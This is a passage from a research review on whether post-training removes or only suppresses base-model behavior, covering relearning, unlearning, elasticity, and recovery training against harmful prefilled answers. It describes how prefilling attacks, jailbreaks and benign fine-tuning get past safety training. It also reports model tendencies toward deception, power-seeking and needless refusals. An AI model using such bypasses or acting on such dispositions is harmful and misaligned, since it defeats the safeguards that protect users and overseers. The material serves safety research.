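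Most of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found were easy to interpret, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind. But these features came from a small model with comparatively light post-training, and from the part of its activations that the crosscoder could reconstruct. Unfamiliar features would most likely be in the part it could not reconstruct.

Researchers could directly test whether reversion brings back base-model features. They would first find features that are active in an open base model but not in its assistant on ordinary text, then make the assistant revert, for example by having it repeat a word many times. If those features reappeared in the assistant's activations while it wrote base-like text, post-training could not have removed them.

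## How quickly old behavior returns under further training

Retraining an assistant is a more direct test of whether it has kept a base-model behavior than finding a base-model feature inside it, because the assistant may no longer be able to use that feature. If a behavior took a huge amount of text to learn but returns after a few hundred examples, the weights must have kept something that made relearning easier.

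The speed of the original learning is the wrong baseline for judging how quickly a behavior returns. A pretrained model learns almost any new skill faster than an untrained one, because it has already learned the language and many related skills. The definition of removal therefore uses a control model that never learned the behavior, which needs to have had the same training in every other respect.

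Here is an invented example. A base model learned to write limericks from 50,000 of them in its pretraining text, and its assistant version never writes one. After retraining on 200 limericks, the assistant writes them as well as the base model did. Since 200 is only 0.4 percent of 50,000, the skill seems to have been there all along. Now suppose the developers build a control by removing every limerick from the pretraining text and repeating the same post-training. The saving from any stored skill is

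saving = 1 − (examples the assistant needs) / (examples the control needs)

If the assistant needs 200 limericks to relearn the form and the control needs 5,000, the assistant needs 96 percent fewer and had kept nearly everything. If the control needs only 250, because it learned about rhyme from other poems, the assistant needs 20 percent fewer. Needing at least as many as the control would count as removal. In Jain and colleagues' toy models, the reduction was sometimes only a third.

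### Elasticity

The best-known claim about relearning comes from a study without this control. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull language models back toward their pretrained behavior, a property it calls elasticity.

Ji and colleagues define inverse alignment and elasticity using a model p₀, which developers align on a dataset D_a to get p₁. Someone then trains p₁ on a much smaller dataset D_b to get p₀′. This is inverse alignment if p₀′ is within some small distance of p₀ on a chosen measure. The original model is elastic with respect to D_a if a simple procedure and a small D_b are enough to achieve this. The definition therefore compares the amount of data needed to restore the old behavior with the amount needed to train the model away from it, and it doesn't cover models that never had that behavior.

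To explain why models might be elastic, they treat training as data compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it. They consider three datasets: a very large D₁ for pretraining, a smaller D₂ for alignment, and a still smaller D₃ for whatever training comes later. The compression rate γᵢ is the length of the encoded dataset divided by its original length, and the normalized rate is

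γ̂ᵢ = log M − γᵢ

where M is the number of distinct sequences the model can tell apart. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, the theorem states that

dγ̂₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ̂₁/dl )

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so adding a little new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. If only SFT counts as alignment, k would be about 6,000 for the OLMo 2 model that Šekrst studied.

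Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and alignment to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff one hardly stretches.

The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent, that k is very large and l very small, and that the model perfectly captures the probabilities of sequences up to some length. It also assumes that these probabilities follow a Pareto distribution in each dataset, with a few very common sequences and many rare ones, and that the distribution has the same parameters in all three. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the theory's main limitation.

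### Training in sequence

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes one model that compresses all three datasets together. Its predictions are the weighted average

p = ( |D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃ ) / ( |D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃| )

This average doesn't depend on the order of the datasets. In practice, developers train on D₁, then D₂, then D₃, and the earlier data affect later stages only through the weights that the earlier training produced.

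Suppose an answer follows a question 1 percent of the time in the pretraining text and every time in the alignment data, and there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text. A model that matched the average of the combined data would answer about 1.1 percent of questions. An actual assistant answers nearly all of them, because it trained on the alignment data last. A theory this wrong about the assistant's starting behavior can't be relied on to predict how further training will change it.

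If chat markers appear in all of the alignment data and none of the pretraining data, a model can learn separate predictions for text with and without them. Adding web text would then leave its predictions in chats unchanged, even if the model is trained on both datasets together.

The direction of the effect is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in γ̂ as worse compression, but by their formula γ̂ rises when the encoded text gets shorter, which is better compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a small third dataset slightly improves the model's fit to the other two. The result about relative size might still hold, but the claim that alignment suffers does not follow from the theorem. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

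### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back toward pretraining is easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets (instructions, truthful answers and safe answers) and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones.

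Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on the instructions) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on truthful answers).

This consistency is impressive, but the backward runs returned a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to its base model. Only the backward runs trained a model toward a state it had already been in, so their lower loss could reflect a trace of that recent stage. The two directions also used different texts, and one set may have been easier to predict.

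The second prediction, rebound, is that models with more alignment training revert faster. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones.

Models with more positive training started with better scores than models with less, but their scores fell faster and ended worse. In each case the scores dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues also found the effect in a 72-billion-parameter model, and when they used DPO for the second stage.

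A score can fall quickly at first and then more slowly even if pretraining has no lingering effect. If every 100 negative examples halve the score, a model that starts at 0.9 loses 0.45 over the first 100, and one that starts at 0.6 loses 0.3. But simple learning like this would not make the model that started higher finish lower, so that result is better evidence for something like elasticity.

It is still unclear what behavior the models returned to. A base model writes both favorable and unfavorable reviews, so a model that writes mostly unfavorable ones hasn't returned to base-model behavior. Under the elasticity theory, scores should drop quickly until they reach the base model's score and slowly after that. Checking whether the slowdown begins at that score would be a much stronger test of the theory than checking only that the drop slows.

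### Which examples pull a model back

In a follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the pretrained model directly. They fine-tuned two finished assistants on harmless instructions to find which examples damaged safety most. They ranked 15,000 examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights, and trained on 3,000 at a time. The last column of the table is the percentage of harmful requests that got past the model's safety training.

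| Model and examples used | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, original assistant | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
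| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

The original assistants failed only 2.1 and 3.2 percent of the time. Training on the examples with the largest gradients did the most harm and left both models closest to their pretrained versions. This supports one part of the elasticity claim, because the training data were harmless and nobody was trying to reverse the alignment. Llama still stayed much closer to the assistant than to the base model.

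Larger updates can't fully explain the harm. In a longer experiment with Qwen, limiting gradient size reduced the attack success rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent, while choosing middling examples reduced it to 10.2 percent.

Most of the examples with large gradients called for a very short answer where the assistant would have written a long one. Learning to be brief could by itself make a model's output more like a base model's, so the drift may have been partly a change of style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights in the opposite direction from alignment. They found a modest tendency to do so in parts of the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, and none in the middle layers.

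### A base-like model made from gpt-oss

In 2025, Jack Morris tried to undo the post-training of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI had released without its base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that his version, gpt-oss-20b-base, no longer reasons before answering and gives freer, less censored responses. According to its model card, it can generate arbitrary text, as a base model does.

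Morris did this by adjusting only 0.3 percent of the parameters over 1,500 steps of 16 web-text samples each, or 24,000 samples in all. That is too little text for a network to learn English from, let alone the facts and styles that web pages contain, so nearly everything the new model needed to write such pages must have survived post-training.

The retraining could have restored the original base model's probabilities or produced a new text predictor from the same knowledge. Either would write plausible web pages, because training on web text teaches a model to write web text regardless of what its weights had kept. Telling the two apart would require a comparison with OpenAI's base model, and no such comparison appears to be public. Researchers could run the same experiment on Olmo 3, whose base model is public, and measure the KL divergence between the retrained model and the original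 base model.

### Facts that return without being retaught

When researchers retrain a model on the behavior they are testing for, the training may teach that behavior anew instead of recovering it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others.

They define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if

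I( U(θ); Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would look no different if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any held-out fact the model recovers must still have been in the weights, because the retraining data didn't contain it.

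One study tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous science, and found that they mostly hid the facts rather than removing them. Where unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge, retraining on some of the facts always brought accuracy on the rest back to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

As a control, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of their randomly generated birthdays. After retraining on some of them, it scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the retraining revealed very little about the other birthdays. This control covers only the invented birthdays, but for real facts the argument depends on the chosen facts being truly independent.

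The main experiment gave a different result for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining restored less than 35 percent of the original accuracy, leaving the model close to the never-taught control. Those methods may have removed the birthdays. They could also have hidden each one separately, so that retraining on some wouldn't bring back the others. But when Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays while leaving the information in the weights, the same test raised accuracy from 35 to 83 percent.

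*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that after unlearning, training on data unrelated to the lost knowledge almost completely restored performance.

The same design would work for base behavior. Researchers could retrain an assistant to continue English news articles, then check whether its continuations of recipes or Korean forum posts also moved toward the base model's. If they did, the retraining would have released behavior the assistant had already stored. The web text Morris used was too broad for this test because it probably included most kinds of text a base model writes.

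### Identical outputs, different contents

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model's behavior can't show whether post-training suppressed an old behavior or removed it. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control, which they call an oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero.

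A bilingual model and a model that had never learned Korean came to behave almost identically, and neither seemed to know Korean. But when both were trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. Models that had once learned multiplication and division also relearned them faster than models that never had.

The team also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. It relearned about as slowly as the oracle did, so the formerly bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from its old weights rather than from copying the oracle.

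Post-training is far less thorough than this. It changes a model's outputs on a limited range of prompts and doesn't train the model to match one that lacks the old behavior. If training to near-perfect agreement left so much Korean in the model, ordinary post-training probably leaves a good deal of base behavior too. The comparison is inexact because the copying stopped once the outputs matched, while long reinforcement learning can keep changing a model after its behavior looks right.

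Distillation into a new network also works as a removal method. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The new network kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

A cheaper version damages the old network instead of replacing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

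Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, and α and β control how much of the old network survives. The team then repaired the damaged network by training it to copy the undamaged one. Larger values of α made relearning slower but meant the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, where it also reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88 percent.

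Two assistants that users can't tell apart may differ in whether they retain suppressed base-model behavior. An assistant that developers train from a base model's weights may still have it. If an assistant instead started from random weights and learned only by copying another assistant's outputs, it would have only what those outputs conveyed. Many distilled models fall between the two, because developers start with a pretrained network and train it on a stronger model's answers.

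### Models that never learned

Lee and colleagues' control model was tiny. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built larger controls by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Those safeguards were meant to block knowledge the models already had. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles rapidly undid one of them, but it had no effect on the filtered models. For factual knowledge, a model that never learned something is clearly different from one that learned it and was trained not to show it.

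The filtered models lacked certain facts about biology, but they could still read and use those facts when a prompt supplied them.

Dispositions seem to follow a different pattern. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another group that had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its pretraining data, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without specific source documents. If so, filtering can't easily produce a model that never had a given disposition.

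### Dispositions set in pretraining

Researchers can still vary how much a disposition appears in pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on text that differed only in its content about AI. They asked each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

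The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the rate to 31 percent. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the total, reduced it to 9 percent. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, but the difference between the base models remained. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

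This shows that pretraining dispositions can persist through post-training, but not that they would persist through training aimed at removing them. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so post-training did little to counter the dispositions that Tice and colleagues measured. They also didn't test long reinforcement learning.

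Two of their results also count against a simple theory in which the larger dataset determines behavior. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. For base models, synthetic documents had the greatest effect when they came late in training. Putting 500 million tokens of good examples into the final 1 percent of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when about ten times as many were spread throughout. The spring version of elasticity doesn't account for timing, which seems to have mattered here at least as much as quantity.

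These models would make good controls for a relearning test. Researchers could take the post-trained versions of the filtered model and the model trained on text about bad AIs, train both toward misaligned choices, and compare how quickly they change. If post-training had only suppressed the bad disposition, the second model should change faster.

### Return in both directions

Even with a proper control, a fast return doesn't show that the old behavior is the model's deeper state. If a small amount of training can make an assistant behave badly and a similar amount can make it behave well again, then both behaviors can be brought back quickly.

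Further training can partly reverse the effects of fine-tuning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. The models became broadly harmful, with an average score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on the same questions with correct answers lowered the score to 0.43. In the largest model it fell from 0.80 to 0.18, and the models' stated preference for harmful options fell from 0.92 to 0.09.

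This result would make good behavior the deeper state, by the reasoning behind elasticity. GPT-4.1 was a finished assistant before the experiment, so the training brought back behavior that post-training had instilled. However, that behavior often returned only partly. The smallest model, trained on 6,000 samples of insecure code and then 6,000 of secure code, ended up slightly more harmful than it was before the secure-code training. Vaugrante and colleagues compared the models' final behavior rather than how quickly it changed. They also had no control model that had never been taught the behavior, so their results illustrate the objection without proving it.

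Ji and colleagues' own results suggest the same thing. They saw the same rapid rebound when they reversed the order of training, using negative film reviews first and positive ones second. Elasticity can explain this if the base model lies between the two extremes and trained models are pulled back toward it from either side. But the results are also consistent with a model easily losing whatever it learned most recently.

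Some evidence suggests that what a model learns in pretraining is harder to remove than what it learns in fine-tuning. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, facts from pretraining came back after every unlearning method tested, while two of the three methods seemed to remove facts from fine-tuning. That comparison includes only one set of fine-tuned facts, and facts may behave differently from habits.

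A fair test of how deeply post-training changes a model would measure how much less data the model needs to relearn a behavior than to learn it the first time, for both assistant and base-model behavior. Researchers would turn a base model into an assistant, retrain it until it matched the base model again, and then make it an assistant a second time. If the second conversion took far less data than the first, then assistant behavior would have persisted through retraining that seemed to remove it, just as base-model behavior had persisted through the first conversion.

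The examples available so far don't suggest that bringing back base-like text takes less data than creating an assistant. LIMA turned a base model into a passable assistant with 1,000 examples, while Morris used 24,000 to turn an assistant into something like a base model. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and neither project looked for the smallest number of examples that would work.

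## Training models to recover after they have reverted

An assistant that slips into base-like text can return to behaving like an assistant. Some of Claude's reverted outputs in 2026 ended with a passage in which Claude disowned the preceding text, and recovery training deliberately teaches a model to do this.

Nearly all the published experiments concern safety. Researchers write the start of a harmful answer for the model (called prefilling) and count how often it goes back to refusing. A harmful answer differs from raw text continuation because it can sound exactly like an assistant, but in both cases the model has to break off from text it would otherwise extend.

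### Why ordinary training rarely covers bad text

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) gives two reasons why ordinary post-training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer it has already started. First, people writing SFT examples don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Second, once RLHF has taught the model to open with a refusal, the model almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what would follow.

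An equation from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much this rarity matters. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, uses it to predict how reinforcement learning will change a behavior that appears in a share π of responses. If the behavior earns a reward g standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds L change at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

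where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose a model reverts in one response in 100,000 and recovers in a tenth of those cases. Recovery then appears in one response in a million, and π(1 − π) is about 0.000001. If every training attempt starts from reverted text instead, π is 0.1 and π(1 − π) is 0.09. With the same g, the log-odds of recovery rise about 90,000 times as fast.

A model can also look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its responses to 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with short refusals, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent. The base model could already finish a refusal, so post-training mainly had to supply the first words. Starting the aligned models' answers with harmful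 text raised their rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50 percent as the openings got longer.

On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. This suggests that the aligned model's behavior later in a response stays close to the base model's. But part of the decline may occur because later tokens are usually easier to predict, so two models can agree on them regardless of what post-training changed.

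Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 near the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They then lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the assistant did, in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of four-token harmful openings from 47.5 to 0.2 percent.

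They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete training. But if the base model favors a token more than the post-trained model does, post-training made that token less likely, so the token is also a sign of change. Their method exaggerates existing differences between the two models. Post-training had evidently shifted the model's predictions in the right direction even beyond the opening, but too weakly.

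### The autoregressive-consistency theorem

A language model tends to continue the kind of text it has begun. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026) calls this tendency autoregressive consistency and uses it to derive a theorem about why safety training concentrates on the first few tokens.

The main assumption is that after some position t_c in a response, the base model gives each of the response's tokens a probability above 1 − ε, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. In SFT, the gradient that raises a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the tokens that follow the first words of a refusal. The same factor applies to the rejected answers in DPO, so training can hardly push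 down the later tokens of a harmful answer either.

The theorem covers K steps of gradient descent. It also assumes limits on the size of the loss gradient (G) and on how sharply the model's outputs respond to its weights (summarized here by α). If the learning rate satisfies

η ≤ ( √(ε + ε₂) − √ε ) / (αKG)

then the next-token probabilities after t_c stay within ε₂ of the base model's.

Multiplying both sides by KG shows that this condition limits the total distance the weights can move, so doubling the number of steps requires halving the learning rate. The theorem therefore applies to short or gentle training with SFT or DPO, but doesn't cover long runs of reinforcement learning.

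Real models also fall well short of the main assumption. On 256 harmful requests, two Llama base models became more confident after the first few tokens of a response, but their average probability for the next token levelled off at around 0.5, which makes ε about 0.5. The proof limits the sensitivity of later tokens to C√(2ε), where C is the general limit on how fast the model's scores can change. When ε is 0.5, this equals C, so the proof gives later tokens no special protection. The researchers describe their measurements as support for a soft version of the assumption, not as literal confirmation.

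The theorem is best taken as explaining a tendency that other training choices can counteract. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

The remedy that follows from the theorem is to train the model on bad text anywhere in a response, starting from wherever it is most likely to carry on. For a request x and a refusal r, training minimizes

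−log p(r | x, s*), where s* maximizes H(s) − R(s)

Here s is a partial response that has gone wrong. H measures how readily the current model would continue the harmful text, and R measures how readily it would restart a refusal. In the experiments, the researchers tried a short piece of harmful text at 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the worst case.

### Fixed examples of turning back

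Qi and colleagues proposed the simplest form of recovery training in 2024. Each example begins with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. In the version that later researchers tested, the loss is −log p(r | x, h), where x is the prompt, h is the harmful opening and r is the refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write h. After this training, the model's differences from the base model extended further into a harmful answer. When Bach and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening fell from 23.0 to 0.8 percent.

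Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special reset token that lets the model discard a bad start. When the model produces the token, the software hides everything before it from the user, and the model answers again with the bad text still in its context.

They trained the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 12,260 pairs of general answers and 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A classifier found a point at which each unsafe answer had already become unsafe. If u is the text up to that point and y⁺ is the safe answer, SFT minimized

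−log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

DPO then trained the model to prefer a response that became unsafe, reset and ended safely over one that stayed unsafe. It also trained the model to prefer a safe answer without a reset over one that reset for no reason and then became unsafe.

Llama's rate of unsafe outputs on 1,033 test prompts fell from 5.2 percent with ordinary SFT and DPO to 1.5 percent with backtracking. The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1 percent, but the results table lists 6.1 percent as Gemma's rate with backtracking, down from 10.8 percent.

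SFT alone barely helped. Llama still gave unsafe responses 4.8 percent of the time and used the reset token on only 0.2 percent of the prompts. After DPO, it used the token on 49.9 percent. Many of those resets must have been false alarms, since the baseline model was unsafe only about 5 percent of the time, but the models virtually never reset on ordinary tasks.

### Reinforcement learning from a bad start

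Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they can make mistakes there too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues start reinforcement learning partway through a flawed chain of thought. They first released this method, RECAP, in 2025.

The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. Some of the harmful requests were followed by up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model, and some of the harmless ones by reasoning that led toward a needless refusal. The model then had to continue from the inserted text. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the loss excluded the inserted text, so the model could get a high reward only by overriding that reasoning.

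Peng and colleagues tested whether a Llama-based reasoning model with 8 billion parameters could recover from unsafe reasoning that came from a different source. The share of safe answers was 45.1 percent before training, 57.5 percent after SFT, 79.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.7 percent after RECAP. RECAP also made the model slightly more helpful on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it less helpful on them.

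Two further experiments suggest that the model learned to override bad reasoning. Training it with safe reasoning already inserted worked worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because the model could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning into every safety prompt worked less well than inserting it into half, because the model never practiced starting safely by itself.

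*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its bad starts from the model in training, whereas RECAP's are fixed in advance and come from other models. A second model checks the reasoning token by token. If it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the fragment. Later attempts start from these fragments, and new fragments replace the oldest, so the model keeps practicing on its recent mistakes. The reward is 1 for a safe response to a harmful request or a safe, helpful response to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

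The team compared its method with its own runs of RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
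| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

RECAP did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The team's explanation is that the stronger a model is, the less its mistakes resemble those of other models. But on plainly harmful requests, several methods did about as well as Self-ReSET.

### Why reinforcement learning has tended to win

Training on a fixed example teaches a model to imitate one way of recovering from one mistake, usually one the model didn't make itself. Reinforcement learning rewards any recovery that ends well and compares good and bad attempts from the same starting point. It can also adapt as the model's mistakes change during training.

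The experiments support this only loosely. In the backtracking study, DPO worked much better than SFT, but DPO also learns from fixed pairs, so the result shows the value of comparing good responses with bad ones, not of letting the model explore. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no flawed starts, achieved about half of RECAP's lead over SFT.

The choice of starting point may matter more than the training algorithm. The remedy based on the consistency theorem uses an ordinary SFT loss, but its starting point is the text from which the current model is most likely to continue. It worked very well on the kind of failure it targeted. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) also uses no reinforcement learning. It turns a model's failed reasoning attempts into examples of recovery, and attributes the limits of ordinary imitation to the lack of such examples.

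### Training an assistant to keep its identity

Developers can also try to prevent a model from losing the assistant role. Reflection gives Beam two "invariants", principles that no instruction should override. They are safety and Beam's identity as an AI assistant.

Reflection first taught this identity through handwritten and synthetic dialogues, half with Beam's default system prompt and half with a generic one. These dialogues made up 0.48 percent of the SFT examples in this part of post-training and 0.01 percent of the tokens. Reflection then used reinforcement learning on realistic questions about the model's identity and on attempts to change that identity, with another model judging the answers.

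This trains a model to hold a role, which is different from training it to return to the role after reverting. A model could answer every question about its identity correctly and still continue a user's unfinished document, where its identity never comes up.

### A second gate or a changed response

If post-training only suppresses base behavior, recovery training adds a second gate further along the response. The first gate controls whether base-like text begins, and the second controls whether it goes on. After some bad text s, the model's distribution over continuations would be

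q(y|s) = ρ · a(y|s) + (1 − ρ) · p₀(y|s)

where a is the assistant's way of turning back, p₀ is the base model and ρ is the probability of turning back. Recovery training raises ρ and leaves p₀ alone. If 1 percent of responses start badly and ρ is 0.9, one response in 1,000 carries on in base-like text, and that text is exactly what the base model would have written.

Under the reshaping interpretation, recovery training also changes the second term. It changes what the model does in states where base behavior used to dominate, so even the responses that don't recover differ from the base model's. Researchers could check this with an open model by collecting those responses and measuring their divergence from the base model.

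The reset token is almost literally a second gate, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues partly tested what happens without it. They lowered the token's score by 20 while the model was running, which cuts the odds of a reset to about two billionths of their previous value. Unsafe outputs doubled to about 3 percent, so the gate clearly accounted for some of the improvement in safety. But the model without backtracking had a rate of 5.2 percent, so part of the improvement probably came from changes elsewhere.

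*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) also offers evidence that much of what a second gate needs exists before any recovery training. The researchers inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response. Without the markers, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. With them, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models, a simple classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones with over 99.5 percent accuracy using the activations at those markers, but it did much less well using the activations at the last ordinary token.

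So the model can still refuse even deep into a bad response, and the chat template can trigger that refusal. Recovery training may only have to teach the model to refuse without the template's markers. This favors a gate, but it is evidence that assistant behavior survives in bad text, not that base behavior survives recovery training.

Two other results suggest that safe behavior is easy to restore after later training weakens it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that adjusting the first one to three steps of reasoning usually kept the rest of the response safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 50 safety examples restored safety after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless samples. Starting the answer with a refusal also helped, and the researchers argue that the model must have kept its safety knowledge, since a fixed phrase can't supply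 any. The 50 examples are better evidence that the knowledge survived, because a refusal phrase also made Qi and colleagues' base models much safer, and base models have had no safety training.

Researchers can help distinguish the two interpretations by testing whether the model still recovers after it reverts in unfamiliar ways and after further training. A gate that responds to particular kinds of bad text should miss other kinds, and a little training should disable it. A deeper change in the model's behavior should be more likely to persist in both tests. Failure is stronger evidence for a gate than success is for a deeper change, because a gate that responds to harmful text in general could also pass.

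### Recovery from unfamiliar text

The cleanest comparison is in the study behind the consistency theorem. Researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat in three ways, then added 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The table shows the percentage of responses that ended up harmful.

| Training | Harmful text at the opening | Harmful text partway through |
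|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3 | 76.6–85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9 | 18.4–34.3 |
| Refusals after the worst of 32 positions | 6.5–21.2 | 2.7–5.9 |

The researchers conclude that recovery learned at the opening of a response transfers poorly to the middle. Even so, it prevented 60 to 76 percent of the failures there, which is a large share given that the model never practiced recovering at that position. Both kinds of recovery training used 50 tokens of harmful text, and both worked less well when the text was longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* found the same weakness on a larger scale. Models with Qi-style recovery training refused only about 40 percent of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

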